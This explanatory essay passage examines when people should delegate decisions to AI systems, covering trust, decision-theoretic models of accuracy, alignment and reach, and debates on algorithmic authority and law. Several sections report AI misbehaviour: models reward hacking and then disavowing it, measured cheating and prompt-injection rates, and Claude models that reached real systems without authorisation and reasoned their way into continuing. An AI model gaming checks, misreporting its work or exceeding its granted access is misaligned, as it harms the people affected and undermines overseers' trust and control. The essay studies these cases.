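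A checker can't verify that the formal statement means what its author intended, as NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* points out. For example, Lean's rules for whole numbers that can't be negative make 3 − 5 equal 0, so someone who forgets this can prove a different theorem from the one intended. Similarly, if the VP ≠ VNP file had mistakenly defined a calculation as one that uses only additions, its theorem would not be Valiant's conjecture. It would be very easy to prove, because additions alone can't produce a product such as *ad*. People therefore still have to read the definitions and the final statement, but that is much less work than following 73,000 lines of proof.

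No program can check a parole decision in this way. Suppose a board is told that a prisoner has a 30 per cent chance of reoffending. If it releases him and he commits a crime, the estimate may still have been right, since three in ten such prisoners would reoffend. If it keeps him in prison, nobody will learn what he would have done. Treatment decisions have the same problem, because a patient who recovers after taking a drug might have recovered without it. A trial can show that the drug usually helps, but not that it was the right choice for a particular patient.

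Parts of these decisions can still be checked. A prisoner can compare the answers on his form with the facts if the board lets him see it, and a doctor can confirm a suspected tumour with a biopsy. An AI system's advice is easier to test when it cites a law or a medical study, but somebody still has to look up the source and see whether it supports the claim. Trust in the rest depends on the procedure's record in similar cases and on reasons that the people affected can examine and dispute.

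## When is it rational to delegate to a reasoner whose aims may differ?

Past results and stated reasons can help people judge whether a reasoner is likely to be right, but anyone who hands over a decision also needs to know what the reasoner will try to achieve. For example, a skilled property lawyer is little use to a couple buying a house if the seller is paying her.

### Why ability doesn't bring good aims

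The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that we can't count on more intelligent reasoners to have better aims. If he is right, a reasoner's intelligence is not enough reason to hand decisions to it. According to his orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. His best-known example is a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

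Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends, which is close to Legg and Hutter's definition. The orthogonality thesis is plausible under that definition. A program that finds the quickest route to a hospital can also find the quickest route away from a bank robbery, and better maps improve both routes without determining where the driver goes.

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected in 2022 that the usual argument for the danger of AI relies on two notions of intelligence, a broad one that makes the machine so powerful and a narrow one that keeps it pursuing a goal such as making paperclips. People who fear superintelligent machines usually assume they would have general intelligence, which in humans includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth pursuing. A machine that could ask this might conclude that a world full of paperclips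 is pointless. If it couldn't, it would lack an important part of general intelligence.

An agent can think about a goal without giving it up. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his own pain as much as anyone does, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this man irrational. Bostrom can accept that, because the man could still be extremely good at getting what he wants.

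The thesis is about what is possible, not how often able reasoners have bad aims. Developers don't choose goals at random, and they try hard to make their systems helpful, but they don't always succeed. They often train a model by rewarding it when its work passes an automatic check, and some models learn to pass the check without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that exploited bugs in the scoring code to get impossibly high scores. The models showed that they knew users didn't want this, and they disavowed cheating when asked. Much better models have since replaced them, and a habit of cheating isn't a final goal like making paperclips, but the case shows that a model can understand what people want and still do something else.

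### Trusting and relying

The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), distinguished trusting people from merely relying on them. Trust, for Baier, means relying on someone's good will, and it leaves us open to harm if the good will turns out to be missing. Kant's neighbours could tell the time by his regular habits, but Baier says he wouldn't have let them down by sleeping in one day. Shoppers who no longer trust strangers not to poison the food on the shelves may still rely on the strangers' fear of the security guards.

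Baier also points out that when we trust someone with something, we give them some discretion. No list of instructions for a babysitter, for example, could cover everything that might happen to a child in an evening. But the discretion has limits, and a babysitter who starts painting the nursery purple because he thinks it would look better is being untrustworthy, even if he means well.

Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system could have good will. Someone who wants to delegate to one doesn't have to settle this, because it may be enough to rely on its regular behaviour, as Kant's neighbours relied on his daily walks to tell the time. But much of our reliance on other people depends on what they stand to lose. A lawyer who cheats her clients can lose her licence and her income. An AI model's maker can lose customers, but the model itself has no licence or income to lose, so the user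 depends more on how it tends to behave.

### Accuracy, alignment and reach

Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, ask how well aligned a delegate has to be. They consider three things:

- **accuracy**, or how close the delegate's beliefs are to the truth;
- **alignment**, or how closely its aims match those of the person it acts for; and
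- **reach**, or the range of options and decision problems open to it.

People often delegate to others whose aims differ from theirs. They hire financial advisers whose fees they would rather not pay, and they accept treatment from doctors who spend less time on their case than they would like. Economists call the resulting difficulty the principal-agent problem. A principal gives a task to an agent with their own motives, who may, as Tomašev and colleagues note, withhold information or act against the purpose of the task. Standard economic models assume that the principal knows how far the agent's interests differ from hers. Herrmann and colleagues think this is unrealistic for AI, so in their framework the principal is unsure what the agent believes and wants.

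### Delegating every decision

The simplest case is one in which Alice and Bob want the same things and differ only in their beliefs. Kevin Dorst and colleagues worked out in 2021 when Alice should be willing to let Bob make every decision for her. She must have what they call total trust in him:

E_A[X | E_B(X) ≥ t] ≥ t, for every quantity X and every number t.

E_B(X) is the value Bob expects X to have, E_A is Alice's expectation, and the vertical bar means "given that". So if Alice totally trusts Bob and learns that he expects a painting to fetch at least £10,000 at auction, she must expect at least £10,000 too. The theorem is that Alice totally trusts Bob if and only if, in every possible decision problem, she expects his choice to be at least as good for her as any choice of her own.

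It is easy to see why nothing less will do. Suppose that learning Bob's opinion of the painting would lead Alice to expect only £6,000, and that a dealer offers to sell it for exactly £10,000. Bob will buy it if he expects at least that much, which Alice thinks he has a 50 per cent chance of doing. She would then expect to lose £4,000, so delegating costs her £2,000 on average. She could lose nothing by refusing the painting herself. Any failure of total trust gives rise to a bad bargain of this kind. (Proving the other half, that total trust is enough, takes more work.)

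Total trust covers every quantity, which includes the price of paintings but also the boiling point of acetone and how much Alice's mother will enjoy a cruise. This is much more demanding than deferring to an expert on her own subject, and few people trust anyone this much.

### When aims differ as well

Herrmann and colleagues extend the result to cases where Bob may want different things from Alice. Let u measure how good outcomes are for Alice, and v how good they are for Bob. Alice should then be willing to let Bob make every decision if and only if, for any two options a and b,

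if E_A[u(a) | B] > E_A[u(b) | B], then E_B[v(a)] > E_B[v(b)],

where B stands for the fact that Bob has a particular set of beliefs and aims. In words, whenever Alice would prefer one option after learning exactly what Bob believes and wants, Bob must prefer it too. This has to hold for every set of beliefs and aims that Bob might have. It also follows that if Bob thinks one event more probable than another, Alice, on learning his beliefs and aims, must think it at least as probable.

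The proof works by finding a decision where a single possible disagreement is enough to make delegating worse. Suppose that Bob books Alice's holidays, and that he might have beliefs and aims that would lead him to choose a hotel that pays him commission. Alice, knowing what he knew, would choose the one by the sea. Now suppose Bob must choose between two holiday plans that differ only if he has those beliefs and aims. In that case, one plan books the hotel that pays commission and the other books the one by the sea, and Bob chooses the first, which is worse for Alice. Otherwise his choice makes no difference, so she expects to lose by delegating.

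The proof assumes that Alice could face any artificial choice of this kind, that Bob knows his own beliefs and aims, and that he might choose either way when he is indifferent. It also assumes that both try to maximise the average value of the outcome, which real people and AI systems often fail to do. Herrmann and colleagues think that delegating to real, opaque systems is even harder.

Bob doesn't need good motives to pass the test. Even if he cared only about keeping Alice as a client, she could still let him decide everything, as long as that motive led him to rank every option as she would.

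The theorem's standard is extreme, because a single disagreement, even over breakfast, is enough to fail it. It doesn't account for how often Bob would choose badly or how much harm he would do, so Alice could gain a great deal by letting him decide nearly everything even if the condition isn't met. But the result gives her a reason to be cautious about an AI agent that handles her email, savings and diary, because the more kinds of decision it makes, the more likely the two of them are to disagree about one.

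### Why limited delegation needs much less

Alice rarely has to decide whether to delegate everything. Herrmann and colleagues give an example in which she makes only one kind of decision. She puts the chance of rain at 50 per cent. Someone will offer her a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, but she doesn't yet know the price. Bob, who shares her aims, will put the chance of rain at either 60 or 40 per cent. Alice considers him much too cautious. She is sure that it will rain if he says 60 and stay dry if he says 40, and she thinks he is equally likely to say either.

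The table gives her expected profit at three possible prices. The last column adds the case where she hears Bob's forecast before deciding for herself.

| Price of ticket | Alice decides alone | Bob decides | Alice hears Bob's forecast, then decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30p | 20p | 20p | 35p |
| 50p | 0p | 25p | 25p |
| 90p | 0p | 0p | 5p |

At 50p, Bob buys the ticket only when he says 60 per cent, so Alice expects to make 50p half the time. At 90p he never buys, though she would want him to if he said 60. They disagree in some cases, but she does no worse by delegating than by deciding alone, whatever the price. Delegating can be worse if the range of decisions grows. If someone offered her a 90p ticket valid only on days when Bob said 60 per cent, she should buy it herself, because Bob would turn it down.

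Alice does best when she hears the forecast before deciding, so she should ask for advice and keep the decision if she can. That depends on her being right about how cautious Bob is. In medicine, doctors who saw an AI system's answer and then decided for themselves have often done worse than the AI alone. Delegating is also better when there are too many decisions for Alice to make or they can't wait for her.

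### Weighing accuracy against alignment

In another of their examples, a box holds −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. Alice receives whatever is in it if someone opens it, and nothing otherwise. Opening the box would give her 2.00 on average, so she would always open it.

Bob knows more than Alice because he learns one value that isn't in the box. If he rules out −5, for example, he knows that the box holds 3 or 8. But opening it may be worth 4 more to him than to Alice, perhaps because he earns a commission, or 3 less, perhaps because he finds it a lot of trouble. The two are equally likely, and Alice doesn't know which is true.

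| Value Bob rules out | Average of the other two | Bob shares Alice's aims | Bob gains 4 by opening | Bob loses 3 by opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 5.5 | opens | opens | opens |
| 3 | 1.5 | opens | opens | leaves it shut |
| 8 | −1 | leaves it shut | opens | leaves it shut |
| **Alice's expected payoff** | | **2.33** | **2.00** | **1.83** |

If Bob shared her aims, he would open the box in the first two cases, and Alice would expect (5.5 + 1.5 + 0)/3 = 2.33. His knowledge would gain her 0.33 over the 2.00 she expects from opening the box herself. If Bob gains an extra 4 by opening the box, he always opens it, so she expects 2.00 and gains nothing from his knowledge. If he instead loses 3 by opening it, he sometimes leaves it shut when she would want it open, and she expects 1.83. Since she doesn't know which Bob she has, she expects (2.00 + 1.83)/2 = 1.92 from delegating and should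 open the box herself.

Smaller differences in aims would not lower Alice's expected payoff. If Bob gained less than 1 by opening the box, or lost less than 1.5, he would make the choices Alice wants, and she would expect the full 2.33. She should also delegate if she thinks the chance that he fully shares her aims is more than 20 per cent, because her expected payoff is then above 2.00 even if the remaining probability is split between the two misaligned Bobs.

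She could ask Bob which value he has ruled out and then decide for herself. But if he gains 4 whenever the box is opened, he has a reason to tell her he has ruled out −5.

### What reach adds

Reach affects which options Bob has, and accuracy and alignment affect how well he chooses among them. In a third example from Herrmann and colleagues, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and aims, but Bob can reach two boxes that she can't. Each box is equally likely to hold any of the listed values.

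| Box | Possible contents | Average | Worth opening? | Who can reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6, 3, 9 | 2 | yes | both |
| 2 | −8, −4, 12 | 0 | makes no difference | both |
| 3 | −10, 2, 3 | −1.67 | no | both |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | yes | Bob |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | yes | Bob |

If each of them is equally likely to come across any box within reach, Alice expects (2 + 0 + 0)/3 = 0.67 by acting for herself, and (2 + 0 + 0 + 2.5 + 5)/5 = 1.90 if Bob acts for her. She would still gain if he charged her a fee of 1.20. In general, she should delegate if

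Σ Q(d) × B(d) > Σ P(d) × A(d),

where d runs over the possible decisions, P(d) is the chance that Alice would face decision d, and Q(d) is the chance that Bob would. A(d) and B(d) are the payoffs she expects if she or Bob makes the choice. The framework allows P and Q to differ because an AI agent that negotiates contracts all night, for instance, meets offers its owner would never see.

Herrmann and colleagues point out that reach can make up for hostility. If the worst of Bob's options is better for Alice than the best of her own, she gains by delegating to him even if he tries to harm her as much as he can. But reach can also make a badly aligned agent much more dangerous. Suppose Bob gets a bonus of 15 per box opened, so he opens every box he can reach. With the five boxes above, Alice still expects 1.57, more than twice what she would get alone. If he can also reach a sixth box, which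 always holds −12, her expected payoff falls to −0.69. An aligned Bob would have left that box shut. Bob's aims are the same in both cases, so the owner of an AI agent should check its alignment again before giving it access to a bank account.

### How often AI systems cheat

To use this framework, people need to know how AI systems behave when they could score well without doing what the user wants. In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan published the rates at which leading models cheated in 25 test scenarios. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8 per cent. Next came three other OpenAI models, then Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, both at 4.1 per cent. The highest rates in Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* are 62.8 per cent for Google's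 Gemini 3.8 Flash and 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7.

Models rank differently on ability than on cheating. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes an index that combines nine tests in areas such as knowledge work, coding and science. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 came first with a score of 65, and Artificial Analysis (2026) placed GPT-6.2 Astra second. So the most able model on this index cheated about five times as often as the runner-up. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the worst cheater, scored 59 in September on the index as it then stood, level with GPT-5.6 Sol at one of its higher settings (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

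Ability and good conduct may still be related. In these figures, the two most able models both cheated far less than Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and OpenAI reports a similar improvement between generations of its own models. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more often, and reports that they cheat in more sophisticated ways. Someone choosing a model therefore can't infer its conduct from its ability score and has to check both.

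Good conduct also involves more than one quality. A model that never cheats to raise its own score could still end up serving the aims of someone who hid instructions in a web page it read. Gray Swan also tested whether outsiders could take control of models by hiding instructions in the material they read. These attacks succeeded 2.3 per cent of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5 per cent against Gemini 4 Carbon, but 64.7 per cent against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3 per cent against one of Nvidia's models.

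Even the lowest cheating rates matter for an agent that works all day. Given 1,000 opportunities like those in the tests, it would cheat about 8 times at a rate of 0.8 per cent and 41 times at 4.1 per cent. Gray Swan says developers should aim for a rate very close to zero. The true rates may also be higher than the measured ones. The UK AI Security Institute counts a model as cheating if it goes outside the scope of its task or does something the rules explicitly forbid. It uses another AI model to detect cheating, and treats its results as lower bounds because that model may miss some cases.

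### Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during tests of the models' hacking skills. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected.

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that everything they saw was part of a simulation. After a longer investigation, it concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. It found that the models were reckless, because they kept trying to complete the task even when this could do harm, and that their reasoning was biased towards conclusions that allowed them to continue.

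The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic replayed parts of it, editing the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but it acted much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw the original evidence piece by piece, without the rest of the task, were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real.

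Mythos 5 could judge the evidence better when nothing depended on the answer, so its aims seem to have affected its beliefs. This is a problem for any framework that treats accuracy and alignment as separate. A delegate's accuracy on neutral questions may therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy when one of the answers would require it to stop work.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised its surroundings were real, but in most replays it carried on.

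Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done, no coordination with other agents and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. They were more like Baier's babysitter than Bostrom's paperclip maker, because they pursued an assigned task but went far beyond the discretion that came with it. The set-up mistake also gave them access that nobody intended. In a properly isolated test, the same recklessness would have harmed no one outside the test.

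Newer models did better in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Both newer models did so only after correctly stating that the situation was simulated, so the result may not show how they would treat real systems. Anthropic was also judging its own products, although it has agreed to give METR wide access for an independent investigation. Anthropic's assessment is unflattering, and the company says its pre-release tests gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

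### Deciding what to hand over

No one can yet confirm that an AI system shares all of their aims, so in practice people have to choose which decisions to give it and how much access it needs. A firm could let an agent draft payments but not send them, or read customer records but not delete them. Tomašev and colleagues note that tasks requiring little private information are easier to give to a less trusted agent.

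An agent may pass part of its work to a second agent, which passes part of that to a third. Tomašev and colleagues warn that small misunderstandings can spread down such a chain if each agent carries out any instruction that doesn't break an explicit rule. Suppose each of five agents has a 95 per cent chance of preserving what the user meant. If their errors are independent and none corrects another's, the last agent has only a 77 per cent chance of doing what the user wanted. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to question an ambiguous request or ask a person to confirm it, even when the request breaks no rule.

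People can also learn from experience how much to delegate. Herrmann and colleagues describe a method in which Alice sometimes decides for herself, sometimes lets Bob decide, and records the results. She increasingly chooses whichever has worked better, but occasionally tries the other again in case she was unlucky with it at first. In their early simulations, this tended to lead her to the better choice, though it is less dependable when payoffs vary widely. The method suits a shop that wants to know whether an AI agent can handle refunds, where a mistake costs a few pounds. It is unsuitable for testing whether an agent can run a nuclear power station, because a mistake there could be catastrophic.

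## Does better judgment give a right to decide?

When Alice lets Bob book her holidays, the decision is hers to give away. Other decisions affect people who never agreed to let anyone make them. Suppose a committee of five doctors allocates the intensive-care beds in a public hospital, and a careful trial finds that, of every 1,000 patients who need a bed, 50 die when the committee decides and 42 when an AI system does. The trial is a good reason to want the AI's help, but it is less clear that it gives the AI, or whoever runs it, a right to decide who gets a bed.

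### Rule by the competent

John Stuart Mill thought people with better judgment should have more say. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he argued that every adult who met some basic conditions, such as literacy, should have a vote, because it is insulting to have no say in one's own affairs. But he thought only a fool would feel insulted that someone who knew more had a greater say. He proposed extra votes for university graduates, members of the professions and some employers, and would have let poorer people earn them by passing an exam. He would have limited the extra votes so that the educated could never run the country for their own benefit.

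On the hospital committee, Mill's scheme might give the AI three votes and each of the five doctors one. The AI's choice would win if at least two doctors agreed with it, and lose if all five opposed it.

According to Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, the American philosopher Jason Brennan first argued only that uninformed and irrational voters should choose not to vote, and later that they should not be allowed to. He compares the electorate to a jury. If jurors ignored the evidence and convicted a man because they disliked his race, it would be unjust to enforce their verdict. Like jurors, voters impose decisions on others by force, so Brennan thinks citizens have a right to a competent electorate. He considers epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, at least less unjust than letting everyone vote.

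Brennan's principle rules out incompetent decision-makers, but a committee isn't incompetent just because something else does better. Brennan would have a stronger case against doctors who refused to look at the trial's results.

### Estlund's reply

In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do. He denies that knowing better gives them the right to decide, and calls the belief that it does the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A surgeon's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, not from the surgeon's skill. Most people have never consented to their government, so its authority needs some other basis.

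Brennan answers that he doesn't commit the fallacy, because he claims only that incompetence is a reason to withhold power, not that expertise is enough to justify it. This is a fair reply, but the people he excludes would still have to obey laws that others made, and someone would have to explain to them why those others may rule.

Estlund thinks such an explanation must be acceptable to all "qualified" points of view. Some views don't qualify, such as the belief that one's own race should rule the others. But a view can qualify even if it is mistaken. Even if the pope knew God's will, that wouldn't entitle a government to force atheists to obey Catholic doctrine, because they could reasonably doubt that he knew it. Estlund thinks people can raise the same kind of doubt about any proposed group of political experts.

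Knowledge still matters. If fairness were all that mattered, we could replace elections with coin tosses, which treat everyone equally because no one can influence the result. Estlund thinks we prefer elections partly because we expect voters to do better than a coin. He compares democracy to trial by jury. A jailer isn't entitled to release a prisoner just because he thinks the jury got it wrong, but he would have little reason to respect the verdict if juries decided at random. A democratic law can therefore bind people even when it is unjust, within limits, because it comes from a procedure that tends to get things right and is acceptable to all qualified points of view. Other procedures may be more accurate but not acceptable to all of them.

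Doubts about the hospital's AI are harder to sustain, because anyone can count deaths, but people can still reasonably reject its aim of preventing as many deaths as possible. Suppose the AI saves ten patients who will each live another 5 years, and the committee would have saved eight who will each live another 30. The AI prevents more deaths, but the committee saves 240 years of life instead of 50. Others might prefer a lottery that gives every patient the same chance. The trial can't settle which aim is right, so a body with authority over the hospital has to choose one. If that body follows an acceptable procedure and then appoints the AI, the AI's authority comes from the appointment, and its record is a reason to appoint it.

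*Estlund on Epistocracy* objects that Estlund's argument doesn't block every form of rule by the competent. Its own, more modest reason for caution is that the available options may depend on who is choosing. If wards lend spare beds to a committee they trust but hide them from a program they don't, the committee might save more lives, despite being worse at allocating any given number of beds.

### Raz's normal justification thesis

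Joseph Raz, whose work inspired the idea of preemption in belief, gave good judgment a more direct role in justifying authority. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. Under his normal justification thesis, an authority is normally legitimate if people better act on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by relying on their own judgment.

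In *The Service Conception*, Kirby identifies two further conditions in Raz's account. Under the dependence condition, directives should reflect reasons that already apply to the people who must follow them. The independence condition excludes matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly.

The AI could meet these conditions for the doctors on the wards. Each doctor has a reason to save lives across the hospital but sees only her own patients, so she may save more by following the AI. The AI would fail the dependence condition if it favoured rich patients because they tend to recover faster, since wealth is no reason to treat someone first. It would also have no authority over whether a dying man should accept intensive care, because he may decide that for himself, even if he decides badly.

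Kirby asks whether Raz also needs a fourth condition, that people must reliably believe that the authority meets the others. *Authority and Expertise* makes a related argument, that an expert's authority can make up for a person's poor judgment only if deciding to obey doesn't require much the same judgment. A doctor who can't predict which patients will survive can still read the results of the trial, even though she can't check the AI's predictions one by one. A voter who is bad at judging policies has no such trial to help him choose a ruler.

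*Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* argues that Raz's thesis doesn't capture when democratic authority is legitimate. If a dictator made slightly better laws than an elected parliament, citizens might act better by following him, but many of us would still think that parliament had the right to make the laws. Raz's thesis is more convincing when applied to instructions within a hospital than to the question of who should govern it.

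### The threat of algocracy

Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, extends Estlund's worry to computers. By "algocracy" he means a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit what people can do, without any machine having to seize power. He compares it to an Amazon warehouse where a program puts each new item wherever there is room. Everyone understands that this saves space, but workers can't find anything unless the program plots a route for them. Danaher fears that public decisions will go the same way, and argues that

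1. legitimate public decision-making must allow people to take part in it and understand it;
2. growing reliance on algorithms limits how far they can do either; and
3. this reliance therefore threatens legitimacy.

He thinks people must be able to question the factors a program uses, and that a rough description of it isn't enough. If a tax office uses a program to choose whom to audit, for example, it can't just tell people that the program finds likely tax evaders.

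Danaher doesn't recommend getting rid of such programs, because they can do a lot of good, such as finding tax evasion that an understaffed office would miss. He considers letting people review the results, but thinks ordinary citizens and judges would have to rely on specialists to explain the program, which would replace rule by algorithms with rule by experts. Giving everyone an AI assistant might not help either. He reports that when people and computers played chess as teams, top players could be at a disadvantage because they second-guessed the computer too often. So people might get the best results by deferring to their assistants, which would leave people no more involved than before.

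The present committee may not meet Danaher's demanding standard, since few patients attend its meetings or could follow its medical arguments. Danaher replies that our dependence on experts is a compromise we should escape if we can. But the public could help choose the AI's aims, such as whether age should count, without following every calculation. The public would also need a way to check that the program follows those aims, because it might have learned to put disabled patients last without anyone intending it.

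### A right to a human decision

Some philosophers and lawyers think people should have a right to a human decision on important matters. Such a right could forbid AI from making certain decisions, or let people opt out of AI decisions or appeal them to a person.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, Tasioulas (2022) argues that we care about how people reach decisions as well as about the results. A cancer patient may want only the most accurate diagnosis, whoever or whatever makes it. But a criminal sent to prison by a robot judge loses something even if the sentence is fair, because no fellow citizen has judged him or can answer for the decision. Tasioulas also thinks that some choices have several acceptable answers. A judge setting bail has to consider the seriousness of the charge, the risk that the defendant will flee, and the effect on his children, and there may be no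 single best way to balance them. *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) goes further and argues that when someone's life or liberty is at stake, even a correct decision by an AI can be an injustice, because a moral agent must own the decision.

Allocating beds resembles both of Tasioulas's cases. Patients want the most accurate prediction of who will survive, as in the cancer case, but someone also has to tell a family that another patient came first.

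Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, considers four possible grounds for such a right:

- people might be more accurate overall;
- those affected might need to take part and give their reasons;
- machines might fail to treat people as individuals or to give reasons; and
- machine decisions might harm society more widely, for example by shifting power.

He concludes that none of them justifies a general right to a human decision. He instead proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", using "well-calibrated" more broadly than forecasters do to include protections for privacy, equality and fair procedure. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes his proposal as a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them.

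Huq discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it. The case shows why people need a way to get errors corrected, but not that a person should have made the original decision. Huq would also keep machines out of decisions that require moral judgment. This large exception would probably cover the choice between saving more patients and saving more years of life.

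### What insisting on a person can cost

If the committee kept deciding a quarter of the hospital's cases and did no better than in the trial, about two more patients in every 1,000 would die than if the AI decided every case. Because patients share the beds, those who died might not be the ones who had insisted on a human decision. This is a strong objection to letting patients opt out, but a weaker one to letting them appeal when they can point to a mistake.

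Huq reports that in 2018 Flint, Michigan, under pressure from the community, stopped using a very effective program for finding defective water pipes, and that the people who took over found far fewer of them. Finding defective pipes doesn't require giving anyone a fair hearing, so it is hard to see what residents gained, except perhaps confidence that the city wasn't neglecting their street.

Keeping people in charge can also preserve their prejudices. Danaher cites the legal scholar Tal Zarsky, who argues that automation can protect minorities from officials' unconscious bias. Zarsky suggests that some members of the majority may prefer human officials because they expect the bias to favour them. Danaher replies that programs can copy human biases, though careful designers may be able to reduce them. The hospital could test its AI by changing only a patient's race or address and seeing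 whether the answer changed. A committee is harder to test this way because doctors may notice what the test is for.

Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, reject the argument that human judgment is so flawed that machines should replace or augment it. They say that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. These considerations are good reasons to have a doctor talk to the family and consider unusual circumstances, but they would have to be very weighty to justify eight extra deaths per 1,000 patients.

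### Responsibility and lost skill

Suppose the AI refuses a woman a bed and she dies. The doctors didn't make the choice, the programmers had never heard of her, and the AI has no medical licence to revoke. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. The hospital's managers can still answer for part of what happened, since they chose the system and should have tested it properly. But they chose it long before she fell ill, so they can't say they considered her case.

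The hospital could make a named doctor responsible for reviewing disputed refusals. She would need enough time, information and power to change the result. Otherwise she would take the blame for decisions she couldn't control, a position the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone".

A committee that stops deciding may also lose the skill, as may have happened to the doctors who found fewer growths without AI after using it routinely. The hospital would then have nobody who could take over if the system failed or notice if it was getting worse. The committee could keep in practice by deciding a random tenth of cases, but at the trial's rates this would lead to nearly one extra death per 1,000 patients. Practising on past cases, without seeing the AI's decisions, would take time but cause no extra deaths.

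### The law in December 2026

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely on automated processing" if these have legal or similarly significant effects. It has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, people can still give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. The rules are stricter for health data, which a hospital could normally use for a fully automated decision only with the patient's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

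The word "solely" makes the rule easy to get round. In *Are rights sufficiently human in the age of the machine?*, a speech on the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary website, the Master of the Rolls, who heads civil justice in England and Wales, described a French judge's concern that a machine can do the calculations and then "advise" an official what to decide. The judge expected officials to lack the time and money to question the advice. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) gives an example from outside the EU. Nevada planned to have AI draft rulings on unemployment benefits for a human referee to check and sign. The state aimed to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes, which is barely enough time to read a hearing transcript.

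The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, when it ruled that a credit agency's score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. Even so, *The Right to a Human Decision* (Adams-Prassl, 2026) concludes that the right has achieved none of its purposes, from accuracy to dignity. Adams-Prassl wants the law to protect people's ability to act for themselves in ways that go beyond putting a human in the process. A proposal to amend the data protection regulation was still going through the EU's legislative process in July 2026, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

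Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it, but the Act doesn't require a person to make each decision.

This duty does not yet apply. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July postponed it, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The Act lists emergency patient triage as a stand-alone use, so the earlier date would probably apply to an AI that allocated emergency beds, unless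 it counted as a medical device.

American law has no general equivalent. Huq cites a 2016 ruling by Wisconsin's Supreme Court that a risk score can't be the determining factor in deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community.

### Which decisions people want to keep

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults about 45 possible uses of AI agents, from booking travel to suggesting a diagnosis. Each person judged one use from each of nine areas of life. Participants were more willing to hand over communication and travel than tasks involving physical health, mental health or work. People who trusted the agent more, or expected it to save them money, wanted more automation, while those who thought automation would make an activity less fulfilling wanted less. Many were happy for AI to do much of the work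 if a person stayed involved or had the final say.

Everyone in the survey had used AI before, so the public as a whole may be more reluctant. Wheeler and colleagues also cite a study by Shao and colleagues of 844 work tasks. Workers in that study most often wanted an equal partnership with AI, and for nearly half of the tasks they wanted more human control than experts thought technically necessary.

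These preferences matter most when people are deciding about their own lives. Someone who enjoys planning her holidays has a good reason to keep doing it, even if an AI would find cheaper flights. But human control over who gets a hospital bed affects other people's chances of survival, so a preference for it can't settle the matter in the same way.

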